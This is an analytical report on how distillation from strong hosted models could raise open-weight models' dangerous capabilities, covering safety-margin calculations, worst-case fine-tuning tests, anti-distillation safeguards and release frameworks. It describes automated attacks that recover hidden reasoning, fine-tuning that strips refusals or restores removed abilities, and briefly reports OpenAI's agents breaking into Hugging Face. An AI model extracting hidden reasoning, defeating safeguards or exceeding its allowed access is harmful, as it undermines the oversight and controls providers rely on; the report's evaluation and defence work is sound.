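A company that runs its own hosted service can use that service as the teacher, as OpenAI did with its own models for gpt-oss. But the strongest teacher may belong to a competitor. If the competitor's terms forbid training on its outputs, a developer who does so without permission is doing adversarial distillation, even for a safety test. The competitor may also detect the activity and block the accounts before the developer has collected enough answers.

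The two companies could agree on a limited licence for testing. Alternatively, the service's owner or an independent laboratory could train the candidate and report only the scores. The developer would then have to hand over the weights before release, which it might not want to do. The risk is smaller if the developer later publishes the weights, since the competitor would soon have them anyway, and greater if the test shows that nobody should have them.

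#### Security

A successful test produces a model that is more dangerous than the candidate. Wallace and colleagues didn't release their fine-tuned weights and described their methods only in general terms. A developer who adds permitted outputs to the training data should protect them too, because someone who stole them could train another model. It would be sensible to limit access to a few people, keep the work on isolated machines and delete the trained models afterwards. Outside reviewers should see the evidence before the developer deletes the models, while they can still test them.

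### Signs that a test was too weak

A low score after worst-case fine-tuning is reassuring only if the training was good enough to bring out a dangerous capability that the model could have shown. Evaluators can check this by using the same procedure to teach the model a difficult but harmless skill that it lacks and its teacher has. If the model doesn't learn that skill, the low score on the dangerous task probably reflects bad training. Wallace and colleagues' biology results suggest that their reinforcement learning worked. They report no such check for the cybersecurity experiment that used solutions from o3's precursor, so it's harder to tell why that training had no effect.

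An assessor should also look at how the scores changed during training. If they were still rising when the developer stopped, more training would probably have raised them further. The developer should report how often the model refused before and after training, as METR recommended. Removing refusals carelessly can damage the model's general ability, so the developer should test that ability on harmless tasks.

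The measured effect also depends on the teacher. A newer teacher helped substantially in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who tests with last year's model may find only a small effect, even if a customer using a current model could do much better. The report should therefore list the teachers, the dates when the developer collected their answers, and the number of answers used.

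Some tests are too hard to detect improvement. Both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 scored 0% on the simulated network attacks without hints. A model that failed at the first step would get the same score as one that failed at the last, so a large improvement could go unnoticed. Irregular's account of GLM-5.2 is more informative because it describes how far the model got before failing. Wide margins of error can also hide improvement. If a student scores 2 points higher but the margin of error on the difference is 6 points either way, the developer hasn't ruled out a gain of 8.

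Developers may also overestimate how well their protections resist tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while other researchers have found in their own tests that the best resist only several hundred. A developer who relies on such a defence should have someone else test it.

Finally, the developer should choose the threshold before training begins and show it to the reviewers. Otherwise the reviewers can't tell whether the developer changed it after seeing the scores. METR suggests that a company whose tests change from one release to the next could share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

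## Allowing for stronger models released later

An evaluation of an open-weight model can go out of date even though the weights stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a copy of its model on the permitted outputs of the best services available, finds that the copy stays below the capability threshold, and publishes the weights. If another company launches a better service six months later, anyone with the weights can train them on better answers than the developer could collect for its test.

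By then the developer can't withdraw the model or make anyone install a corrected version. Hosting platforms can take the original off their sites, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. But a determined person can still find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere.

Even without a new teacher, an unchanged model can score higher if it is given more computing power. Lyptus Research, in a study described by The Decoder, measured cyber skills by the length of task a model could handle, in human working time. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours with ten million. An assessor who tests on a small budget will therefore underestimate what people can do with the model once computing power gets cheaper.

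### Calculating a safety margin

Take the earlier example of an open model that scores 30 and a hosted model that scores 80 without its safeguards. Suppose the capability threshold is 60, and the test has no maximum score, so a future model can score above 100. Rearranging the formula for the performance gap recovered, written here as $r$, gives the trained model's score $F$ from its original score $W$ and the teacher's score $S$:

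$$F = W + r(S - W).$$

If training closes 40% of the gap, the trained model scores $30 + 0.4 \times 50 = 50$, which is 10 points below the threshold. If someone later launches a service whose model scores 110, the same weights reach $30 + 0.4 \times 80 = 62$, which is 2 points above the threshold.

To find the highest starting score that is safe against the future teacher, the developer sets $F$ equal to the threshold $T$ and solves for $W$:

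$$W_{\max} = \frac{T - rS}{1 - r} = \frac{60 - 44}{0.6} \approx 26.7.$$

The *safety margin* is the distance between this score and the threshold:

$$T - W_{\max} = \frac{r}{1-r}\,(S - T) \approx 33.3.$$

The open model scores 30, which is about 3 points too high to publish if the developer wants to allow for a teacher that scores 110. With the current teacher, the margin would be only 13.3 points, so a model scoring up to 46.7 would pass. No margin is needed while the best teacher scores below the threshold, because a student that closes only part of the gap still scores below its teacher.

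Once the weights are public, $W$ no longer changes, so it is more useful to solve for the teacher's score:

$$S_{\max} = W + \frac{T - W}{r} = 30 + \frac{30}{0.4} = 105.$$

The developer can publish this number with the evaluation. It means that the result holds until some service's model scores more than 105.

Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower limit for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but for different reasons. They point out that more kinds of people can modify an open model and that nobody controls where they use it. These reasons would justify a margin even if no stronger teacher appeared.

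#### Changing the share

The calculation assumes that the share of the gap stays the same when the teacher improves. The table shows how much the result depends on that share.

| Share of the gap recovered | Trained score, teacher at 80 | Trained score, teacher at 110 | Highest safe starting score, teacher at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 46 | 47.5 |
| 40% | 50 | 62 | 26.7 |
| 60% | 60 | 78 | None |

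At 60%, even a model that started at 0 would reach 66, so no safety margin would be large enough. At 20%, the developer could publish a considerably stronger model than the one in the example.

For the model that scores 30, the decision changes at a share of 37.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points below the assumed 40%. That gap is smaller than the standard error of 3.6 points on one of the results that Kaunismaa and colleagues reported. A developer that uses its best estimate of the share will underestimate the danger about half the time, so it should use a figure near the top of the plausible range.

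Nobody has established that the share is constant. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that their student model gained more from a newer teacher, but they measured the gain against the older teacher's score. The share could fall if a small student can't follow a much stronger teacher's answers, or rise if stronger teachers explain things better.

A developer can check whether a student closes a constant share of the gap to its teacher by training the same student on several existing teachers. Suppose the student starts at 30, and teachers scoring 50, 65 and 80 raise it by 12, 16 and 18 points. It closes 60%, 46% and 36% of the gap, so assuming a constant share would overestimate what it could learn from a teacher at 110. The developer still has to extrapolate from 80 to 110, but it has some evidence about whether the share rises or falls as teachers get stronger.

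The formula also fails if someone applies it repeatedly. With the teacher at 80, a second round would take the student from 50 to 62 and a third would take it to 69, although by then the student would have little left to learn from that teacher. It might learn more from a new one. If a student at 50 closed 40% of its remaining gap to a new teacher at 110, it would score 74 instead of 62. A developer should therefore test students already trained on a teacher's outputs, as well as the original model.

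The threshold can also change. Tse and colleagues argue that it should depend on how well a society can prevent harm and recover from it. If better defences raised the threshold from 60 to 70, the highest safe starting score against the future teacher would rise from 26.7 to 43.3.

### How far open models are behind

To choose a future teacher's score, a developer needs to know how quickly hosted models improve and how far ahead of open ones they are. Most published estimates give the *lag*, which is how long open-weight models take to reach a level that closed models have already reached. Epoch AI and AISI have both estimated it. So have Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Lyptus Research, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

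| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

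Epoch AI's general estimates come from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bengio and colleagues used the same index in February 2026 and estimated a lag of about a year. Such a large difference suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method, so a developer should try more than one figure in its calculation.

AISI's range covers results from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI has fewer tests of this second kind and treats them as weaker evidence. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, so their lag may be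 slightly shorter than these results suggest.

AISI also warns against projecting its estimate forward. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. The July result doesn't predict whether open models will soon make similar jumps.

None of these estimates gives a separate lag for chemistry or biology. A developer worried about those subjects would do better to test current models on them than to use a figure from cybersecurity.

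#### Months and points

The safety margin depends on how many points the teacher scores above the student, which can't be worked out from a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for that comparison, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Someone who wants to train GLM-5.2 will use the best teacher they can get, so the relevant gap is 9 points.

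The same lag in months can correspond to different gaps in capability scores. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by four months on average, which corresponded to 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about as many points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. A developer should therefore measure the capability gap by scores on the dangerous task itself, and use the lag mainly to judge how soon a better open model will appear.

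### A short lag cuts both ways

If open models are only a few months behind, a better one may soon replace the model under assessment, whatever its safety margin. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August among the year's key open-weight releases. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder, and by October GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

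A simple model shows when replacement matters more than training. Suppose closed models improve by $g$ points a month and open ones follow $L$ months behind. When a leading open model comes out, it is $gL$ points below the best closed model. After $t$ months that gap has grown to $g(L+t)$, and training can recover $rg(L+t)$ points of it. In the meantime, somebody has published a new open model that is $gt$ points better than the old one without this training. The new model overtakes the old trained one when

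$$t > \frac{rL}{1-r}.$$

With a share of 40%, this takes 2.7 months if the lag is four months and 4.7 months if the lag is seven. With a share of 60%, it takes 6 months and 10.5 months respectively. A margin that allows for teachers released two years later may therefore guard against something few people would bother to do, because by then they could download a better model.

That doesn't make the world safer, because the replacement starts from a higher score and can also learn from the newest services. A shorter lag gives people who defend computer systems less time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which they can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

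Newer models may also be slower to surpass an older one on a dangerous skill than in general. Their developers might filter the training data or withhold the weights, leaving the older model as the best one available for that skill. A weaker model can also stay in use because it is cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of its network test cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so a small group may prefer an older, smaller one.

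A developer can't be sure that a competitor will publish a stronger model, so it shouldn't treat its own release as harmless just because one is likely.

### Small increases that add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a substantial one, even if each looks acceptable. Suppose the best open model that anyone can train on permitted outputs scores 40, and each developer may raise that score by at most 5 points. Four releases could bring it to the threshold of 60, and four more could bring it to 80. Every developer would have followed the rule, because each compared its model with a baseline that the previous release had already raised. At the pace of summer 2026, the first four releases would take about four months.

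Hosted services contribute as well. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$F = (1-r)W + rS.$$

With a share of 40%, a service adds 5 points or more to the trained model's score only if it is at least 12.5 points stronger than any earlier service. A company could therefore launch a much stronger teacher and still pass under the 5-point rule.

One remedy is to compare every release with what people could do in a fixed year. If the score was 40 in 2026 and developers agree to allow a total increase of 15, releases can continue until the score reaches 55. The next release that raises the score fails, even if it adds only 2 points to what people can already do. Developers also have to know what was possible in 2026, which gets harder as companies retire their old hosted models and people find better ways to train old open ones.

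An absolute ceiling forbids any release that would raise the trained score above a set level. On a single test, this is equivalent to the fixed-year rule, since a baseline of 40 plus an allowed increase of 15 gives a ceiling of 55. But the developer has to justify a ceiling with evidence about where serious harm begins, which is usually harder to get than the evidence about the past that a fixed year requires.

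Both rules restrict later developers more than earlier ones. Early releases can bring the trained score close to the limit, so a later developer may have to withhold a useful model that would raise the score only slightly. The limit prevents less harm if another company ignores it. A new service can also push the trained score above the limit, even if no one publishes another open model.

Periodic review is more flexible. Tse and colleagues want developers to check regularly whether the overall trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. This takes staff and repeated testing, and a yearly review would have come too late to stop any of the summer's three releases. Reviewers under commercial pressure may also raise the threshold each time models approach it.

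A ceiling with frequent reviews seems most workable for a single developer. The ceiling stops the slow drift, and the reviews let the developer correct the ceiling when the evidence about harm changes.

### When to reopen an assessment

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, later training methods, architecture, use of tools or form of release. Those are all changes that the developer makes. For published weights, many of the important events happen elsewhere:

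- A company launches a service whose model scores above the level the developer allowed for, which was 105 in the example. Outsiders usually can't measure that score without the safeguards, so the company would have to share it.
- An existing service begins to permit answers that it used to block, or reveals more of its model's reasoning.
- Researchers find that training recovers a larger share of the gap, or the same share for less money.
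- Someone publishes a large collection of a strong service's answers, or an open model already trained on them.
- New software or a larger computing budget raises the score of the unchanged weights.
- A new open model takes the lead, which changes the baseline and may make the older model matter less.
- Defences get better or worse, which moves the threshold.
- Somebody uses the model, or a modified version of it, to cause serious harm.

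Before release, a developer should choose the exact levels that will trigger a retest and name a person to watch for them. Otherwise it may put off a retest it expects to go badly.

### What a developer can still do

Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a developer suspends a release if the model crosses a line they consider unacceptable to cross. If the developer finds this out only after publishing the weights, the framework covers what the wider network of platforms, users and defenders can do.

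The developer can ask hosting platforms to remove the model and any dangerous versions of it. It can also monitor publicly shared versions and look for related patterns of abuse on hosted services. Hidden marks in the weights can help investigators trace a modified copy to its source, though a determined person can defeat them. These measures don't reveal what people do on their own machines.

If a retest shows that the old weights can now find a certain kind of software flaw, the developer can privately warn the people who maintain the affected software, and it can also publish a safer replacement model. The warning may achieve more, because the replacement will protect legitimate users who switch to it but won't affect anyone who prefers the old version.

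A company that runs a hosted service controls a possible teacher for other models. Before launching a stronger service, it can also train older open models, including its own, on the answers the service would permit, and then restrict the kinds of answers that raise those models' scores most.

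## Choosing the form of release and the safeguards

A company can make it harder to train other models on its hosted model's outputs by restricting the most useful answers, hiding the model's reasoning, checking who its customers are, looking for coordinated accounts, and warning its competitors. A developer of an open-weight model has to decide how widely to share the weights, from publishing them immediately to keeping them in-house. All of these measures burden legitimate users to some degree, and some barely affect training on permitted outputs.

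### Protecting a hosted model

#### Hiding the full reasoning

OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. The exact text can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model. In November 2026 the company reported how often automated attackers recovered the hidden text in an internal test. Asianet Newsable gives the results for reasoning from an earlier request and from the current one:

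| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker would use whichever route works better. The better route succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The attacker's best success rate therefore fell by a factor of 60, whereas the first row alone shows a fall by a factor of 270.

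That is still a large improvement, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it changed both the model and the safeguards between the two columns. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese technology news report, the figures combine results from six attacking models. If each made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.9% could mean that all six succeeded 0.9% of the time, or that one succeeded 5.4% of the time and the others never did. An assessor should therefore ask for the best attacker's success rate.

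The protection covers only text that OpenAI never meant customers to have. Even if nobody recovered the hidden reasoning, people could still save everything they normally see and train models on it. OpenAI used this visible text as the baseline in its own transfer study.

Hiding the reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. O’Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for this text and need it to follow what an autonomous system is doing. He accepts that it isn't always reliable but says it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong, so without it a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices. A company could reduce this risk by showing the full reasoning to outside auditors. Researchers are looking for ways to alter reasoning so that people can still follow it but a student model learns little from it.

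#### Vetting users

A company can reserve its most sensitive scientific and cyber functions for customers whose identity and work it has checked, so that anonymous users can't collect the answers these functions produce.

Suppose an open model scores 50 after training on all the answers a service gives the public. The company then reserves its most advanced biology answers for vetted laboratories, and training on the remaining public answers raises the model's score only to 42. The restriction lowers the score by 8 points for anyone limited to the public answers, but it has no effect if a vetted customer trains on the reserved answers or passes them to someone else who does. An assessor should therefore train one student model on the answers available to the public and another on those available to vetted customers.

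Some people will also get through the checks dishonestly. CNAS counts evading identity checks and using false credentials among the forms of unauthorised access.

Vetting also shuts out honest people. A student, an independent security researcher or a small clinic may have no institution to vouch for them, and even those who pass vetting have to wait. Toner told the senators that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. This is easiest when only a narrow set of outputs is useful for training. If a student model learns mostly from ordinary chemistry answers, however, the company would have to vet everyone who asks about chemistry.

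#### Watching for coordinated use

Distillation campaigns can look harmless when each account is viewed separately. In the campaign that OpenAI reported in September, the users it counted averaged about four requests each over two days. The much larger Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit on each account would have done little to stop either campaign, so the company has to compare activity across accounts.

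OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for unauthorized distillation, and the pace increased significantly over the summer, Asianet Newsable reports. This could mean more copying, better detection or both. The figures don't include accounts that OpenAI missed. In the campaign OpenAI disclosed in September, the earliest activity it observed was in the first week of July. Users whose accounts are blocked still keep the answers they have already received.

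This kind of monitoring works best against large campaigns, since a small group may not stand out. It can also flag innocent customers, such as the archivist from the start of this report, whose two thousand similar requests to catalogue old letters look a lot like someone building a training set. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million customers are collecting answers for an unauthorised student. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and about 5,000 innocent customers. Since about 85% of the flagged accounts would be innocent, someone has to review them before the company blocks any.

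#### Sharing warnings between companies

A group that loses its accounts with one company can move to another. OpenAI tells other providers about the technical signs of attacks it has found, according to Asianet Newsable. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Sharing warnings matters most when several services are equally useful as teachers. In the earlier example with two such services, neither company could achieve anything by tightening its protections alone. Shared warnings let both act against the same group before it collects enough outputs from either to train a model.

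The arrangement doesn't cover companies that don't join, and it can't help when the teacher is an open-weight model running on somebody's own machine. It also makes mistakes worse for customers, because a person wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several services. Companies can limit this by sharing patterns of activity instead of customers' names, and by checking their own evidence before they block anyone.

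#### Refusing more

Refusals leave fewer permitted answers for everyone, including customers who pass every check. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments, a student model limited to permitted answers gained about a third less than one trained on forbidden answers. To reduce the gain further, a company has to refuse requests that its safeguards currently treat as harmless.

It can find out which refusals would help by removing groups of answers from the training data and training the student again. These results are invented:

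| Permitted answers the service would stop giving | Student's score after training | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% |
| Group A | 49 | 2% |
| Group B | 48 | 3% |
| Groups A and B | 40 | 5% |
| All science answers | 33 | 40% |

Refusing either group alone seems to make little difference, because the student can learn nearly the same things from the other. Refusing both lowers the score by 10 points and affects 5% of legitimate requests. Refusing all science answers lowers it by another 7 points but affects eight times as many requests. Most companies would stop at the fourth row. They should also keep the details of the test confidential, since those details show which answers are most worth collecting.

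Defenders may lose the most from extra refusals. A security team could face the same refusals that stopped SaferAI from finishing its cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7. Some defenders will move to a more permissive service or an open-weight model, as will some malicious users. A company can reduce the effect by refusing requests from the public while still answering vetted users.

### Forms of release for an open model

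A developer who has trained a model with the intention of publishing it doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Form of release | Who can change the weights | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Issue warnings or publish a safer version |
| Staged release | Selected testers or nobody at first, then anyone | Stop before the final stage |
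| Vetted download | Approved users, and anyone they give a copy to | Turn down new users and enforce contracts |
| Service only | Only the developer | Tighten filters, block users or withdraw the model |
| Withholding | Only the developer | Choose any of the other forms later |

*Staged release* starts with a few vetted users and widens access, up to open weights, as evidence comes in. It gives defenders time to prepare, but after the last stage the risk is the same as after a full release. Its value therefore depends on what people do in the meantime and on whether the developer would stop widening access if the evidence were bad.

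A *vetted download* can become a full release by accident. If each approved organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with ten organisations and about 63% with two hundred. Contracts offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

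*Service only* prevents outsiders from training the model on other models' outputs, but they may still be able to train other models on its outputs. A developer who chooses this form for safety therefore still needs the protections described above. The developer also needs them if customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines without receiving the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safeguards.

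*Withholding* avoids both problems unless somebody steals the weights. Nobody outside the company benefits from the model either.

### Inkling

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives the company's reasons and proposes judging both the model and the "ecosystem" it enters, meaning the people and systems that would have to cope with misuse.

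Thinking Machines evaluated the model with its own tests, outside testers and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

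Neither model was among the most capable available, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. It also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, for example because people can customise it.

That last point matters for distillation because two models with the same score can improve by very different amounts when trained on the same answers. Suppose an older open model and a new one both score 30. If training on the same permitted answers takes the older one to 50 and the new one to 58, publishing the new model adds 8 points to the score people can reach, even though the original scores were equal. The fine-tuning study supports a conclusion about this risk only if its training data included answers from strong hosted models and the testers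 trained an older model in the same way.

The ecosystem's defences are harder to score. Thinking Machines wants several layers of defence, such as organisations that can fix their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and research on using AI models to strengthen defences. For a more concrete assessment, an assessor could measure how long users of important software take to install a security update, or how often a defence team detects a simulated attack.

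The company's rule is to choose at each step "the most open option the evidence supports". The company points out that a model held back today may become less risky to release as defences improve. The developer can't take back a published model, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, including through its online service, and published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations. The two-week delay probably gave security partners enough time to find flaws in their own products and repair some of them. It may not have given customers enough time to install the repairs, and in Epoch AI's Firefox test GLM-5.3 was faster than the updates. An assessor should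 judge this head start by how many systems were safer when the weights came out, which is a stricter test than counting the flaws the partners found.

The delay would have helped much less against a biological threat, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take far longer than a software update. It also gave no protection against stronger teacher models that appear later. Only a safety margin or withholding the weights can address that risk.

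The stages were a real safeguard only if some test result would have stopped Z.ai from publishing the model. For example, the company could have set a score in advance at which it would keep the model as a service. If it had already decided to publish, the early testing could only have affected the release date.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The account of GLM-5.3 comes from a framework that Z.ai published in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Three of the framework's eight named contributors work for Z.ai, so the company helped write the guidance that presents its own release as an example.

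Tse and colleagues sort models into zones by the risk that remains after protective measures:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Full release, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Staged release, vetted access, or a service while the evaluation of the weights continues |
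| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a red line | None until the developer has evaluated the model again |

The assessor chooses the zone by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can prevent harm or recover from it, rather than by relying on a single score. The same model could therefore be green one year and yellow another. This is realistic, but it leaves a lot to judgement, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones.

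Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the abilities a well-resourced group could bring out through fine-tuning, and call for worst-case tests before release. They don't ask developers to train the model on other models' outputs. They mention distillation once, alongside methods such as model merging, in a list of changes that a model's built-in safeguards should withstand. Testing the safeguards against these changes shows whether refusals survive, but not what new abilities the model could gain from a stronger teacher.

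The omission could change a model's zone. In the earlier example with a threshold of 60, an assessor who looked only at the open model's own score of 30 could reasonably call it green. But the model scores 62 with a stronger future teacher, so it probably belongs in yellow at least. Since the green zone already requires acceptable risk from modified versions, assessors could add this test without rewriting the framework.

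Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what people could do with a model, but the result is still a lower bound.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which had built its reputation partly on models that anyone could download, published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company places a model at one of three levels in each area by comparing it with other models:

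| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, applies strict protections, and gets its ethics committee's approval |
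| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | The L2 analysis and approval, plus a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

At L2, the company must also consider a staged release, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can suspend the release, switch to another version or remove a dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

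DeepSeek assesses open weights and hosted services separately. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model online doesn't automatically allow the company to publish its weights. 刘 adds that DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't replace worst-case fine-tuning, because the model's own refusals stay in place.

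The rule for L3 puts the burden of proof on the people who want to publish. The margin could also account for better teachers that appear later.

#### Who checks the margin

DeepSeek records the margin internally, so outsiders may not learn how large it is or how the company worked it out. The red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. 刘 cautions that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will strictly keep the safety commitments they set themselves, especially when these conflict with their commercial interests.

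There are some signs of openness to outside checks. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and that Concordia published the results in November. That is unusual among Chinese developers. The Actualno article cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

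DeepSeek could make its safety margin much easier to judge by publishing the score of the strongest teacher model it allowed for. Outsiders would then know when to ask for a new assessment, even without seeing the confidential tests.

#### A model's level can fall while its risk rises

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 and the best hosted model scores 80. A new, unpublished DeepSeek model that also scores 80 is at L3. If another company then launches a hosted model that scores 110, the DeepSeek model drops to L2, and the special rule about a documented margin no longer applies to it.

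Yet the launch has made publishing the model riskier. When it was level with the best teacher, it had little to learn. If training closes 40% of the new 30-point gap, the model would reach

$$80 + 0.4 \times (110 - 80) = 92.$$

The red-line analysis at L2 may still catch this if the analysts include training on the new service's answers. A safer rule would require a documented margin whenever the trained score is close to a red line, whatever the model's level. L1 models would need the same check, because a model slightly behind the strongest open one could still learn better from the answers or be cheaper to train.

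Training on another model's permitted outputs may also restore dangerous abilities that a developer has removed. Alibaba and Tencent have both released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Actualno article. Assessors should train such a model on a strong AI service's ordinary coding and security answers, then measure how much of the missing ability returns.

### Counting the benefits of openness

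An assessor who counts only risks will always prefer to withhold the weights. The benefits of release are harder to measure, but some have already proved important. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models for other developers, the company turned to GLM-5.2, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. A security team that runs an open model on its own machines can keep working if a hosted service refuses a request or becomes unavailable.

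The Stack also reports research suggesting that GLM-5.2 may have been built using hidden reasoning from other companies' models. If so, a model that helped defenders may have gained some of its skill through the copying that hosted services are trying to prevent.

Open models can also spread economic benefits and influence more widely. Tse and colleagues expect them to increase competition and help developing regions adapt AI to their own needs. Thinking Machines worries that without strong open models, the knowledge of how to train and run such systems would stay within a few laboratories.

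The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national output worldwide. Neither figure measures open-weight AI, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. A developer shouldn't count the value of all open-source work as a benefit of releasing one new model.

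It makes more sense to count benefits the same way as marginal risk, as what the release adds to the models people can already download. If an existing open model translates medical leaflets into a neglected language almost as well, the new one adds only the difference in quality. A developer who calls the added risk small because similar models exist has to accept that the added benefit may be small for the same reason.

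The form of release affects how much of a model's benefit reaches users. Vetted researchers can examine a model before its weights are public, and a hosted service can offer most people its help with coding or translation. But a clinic without a reliable internet connection needs the weights, as does a company that can't send its data elsewhere or a volunteer who wouldn't pass a vetting process. The larger the share of the expected benefit that would go to users who need the weights, the more is lost by withholding them.

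Assessors need to consider defenders' use of the model separately because it can reduce the risk itself. Tse and colleagues say that the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than dangerous abilities improve and reach attackers. An assessor can gather evidence on this by giving the model to defenders first and measuring what they repair. If they find many flaws but fix few, publishing the weights would help attackers more than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

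### A decision table

The table assumes that the developer has set a capability threshold in advance. "Trained score" means the model's score after worst-case fine-tuning, including on permitted outputs from the strongest available services. An assessor should then adjust the choice to account for the benefits of release, particularly when a result is close to the threshold.

| Release | What the tests show | Reasonable choice |
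|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Its permitted answers add little to the best student available | Launch with ordinary safeguards, and retest when a better student appears |
| Hosted service | A small group of answers causes most of a dangerous gain | Reserve those answers for vetted users and watch for coordinated collection |
| Hosted service | Ordinary answers alone take a student over the threshold | Limit the whole service to vetted users, or delay it |
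| Open weights | The trained score stays below the threshold, even with the strongest teacher expected later | Publish the weights and the teacher's score that would trigger a retest |
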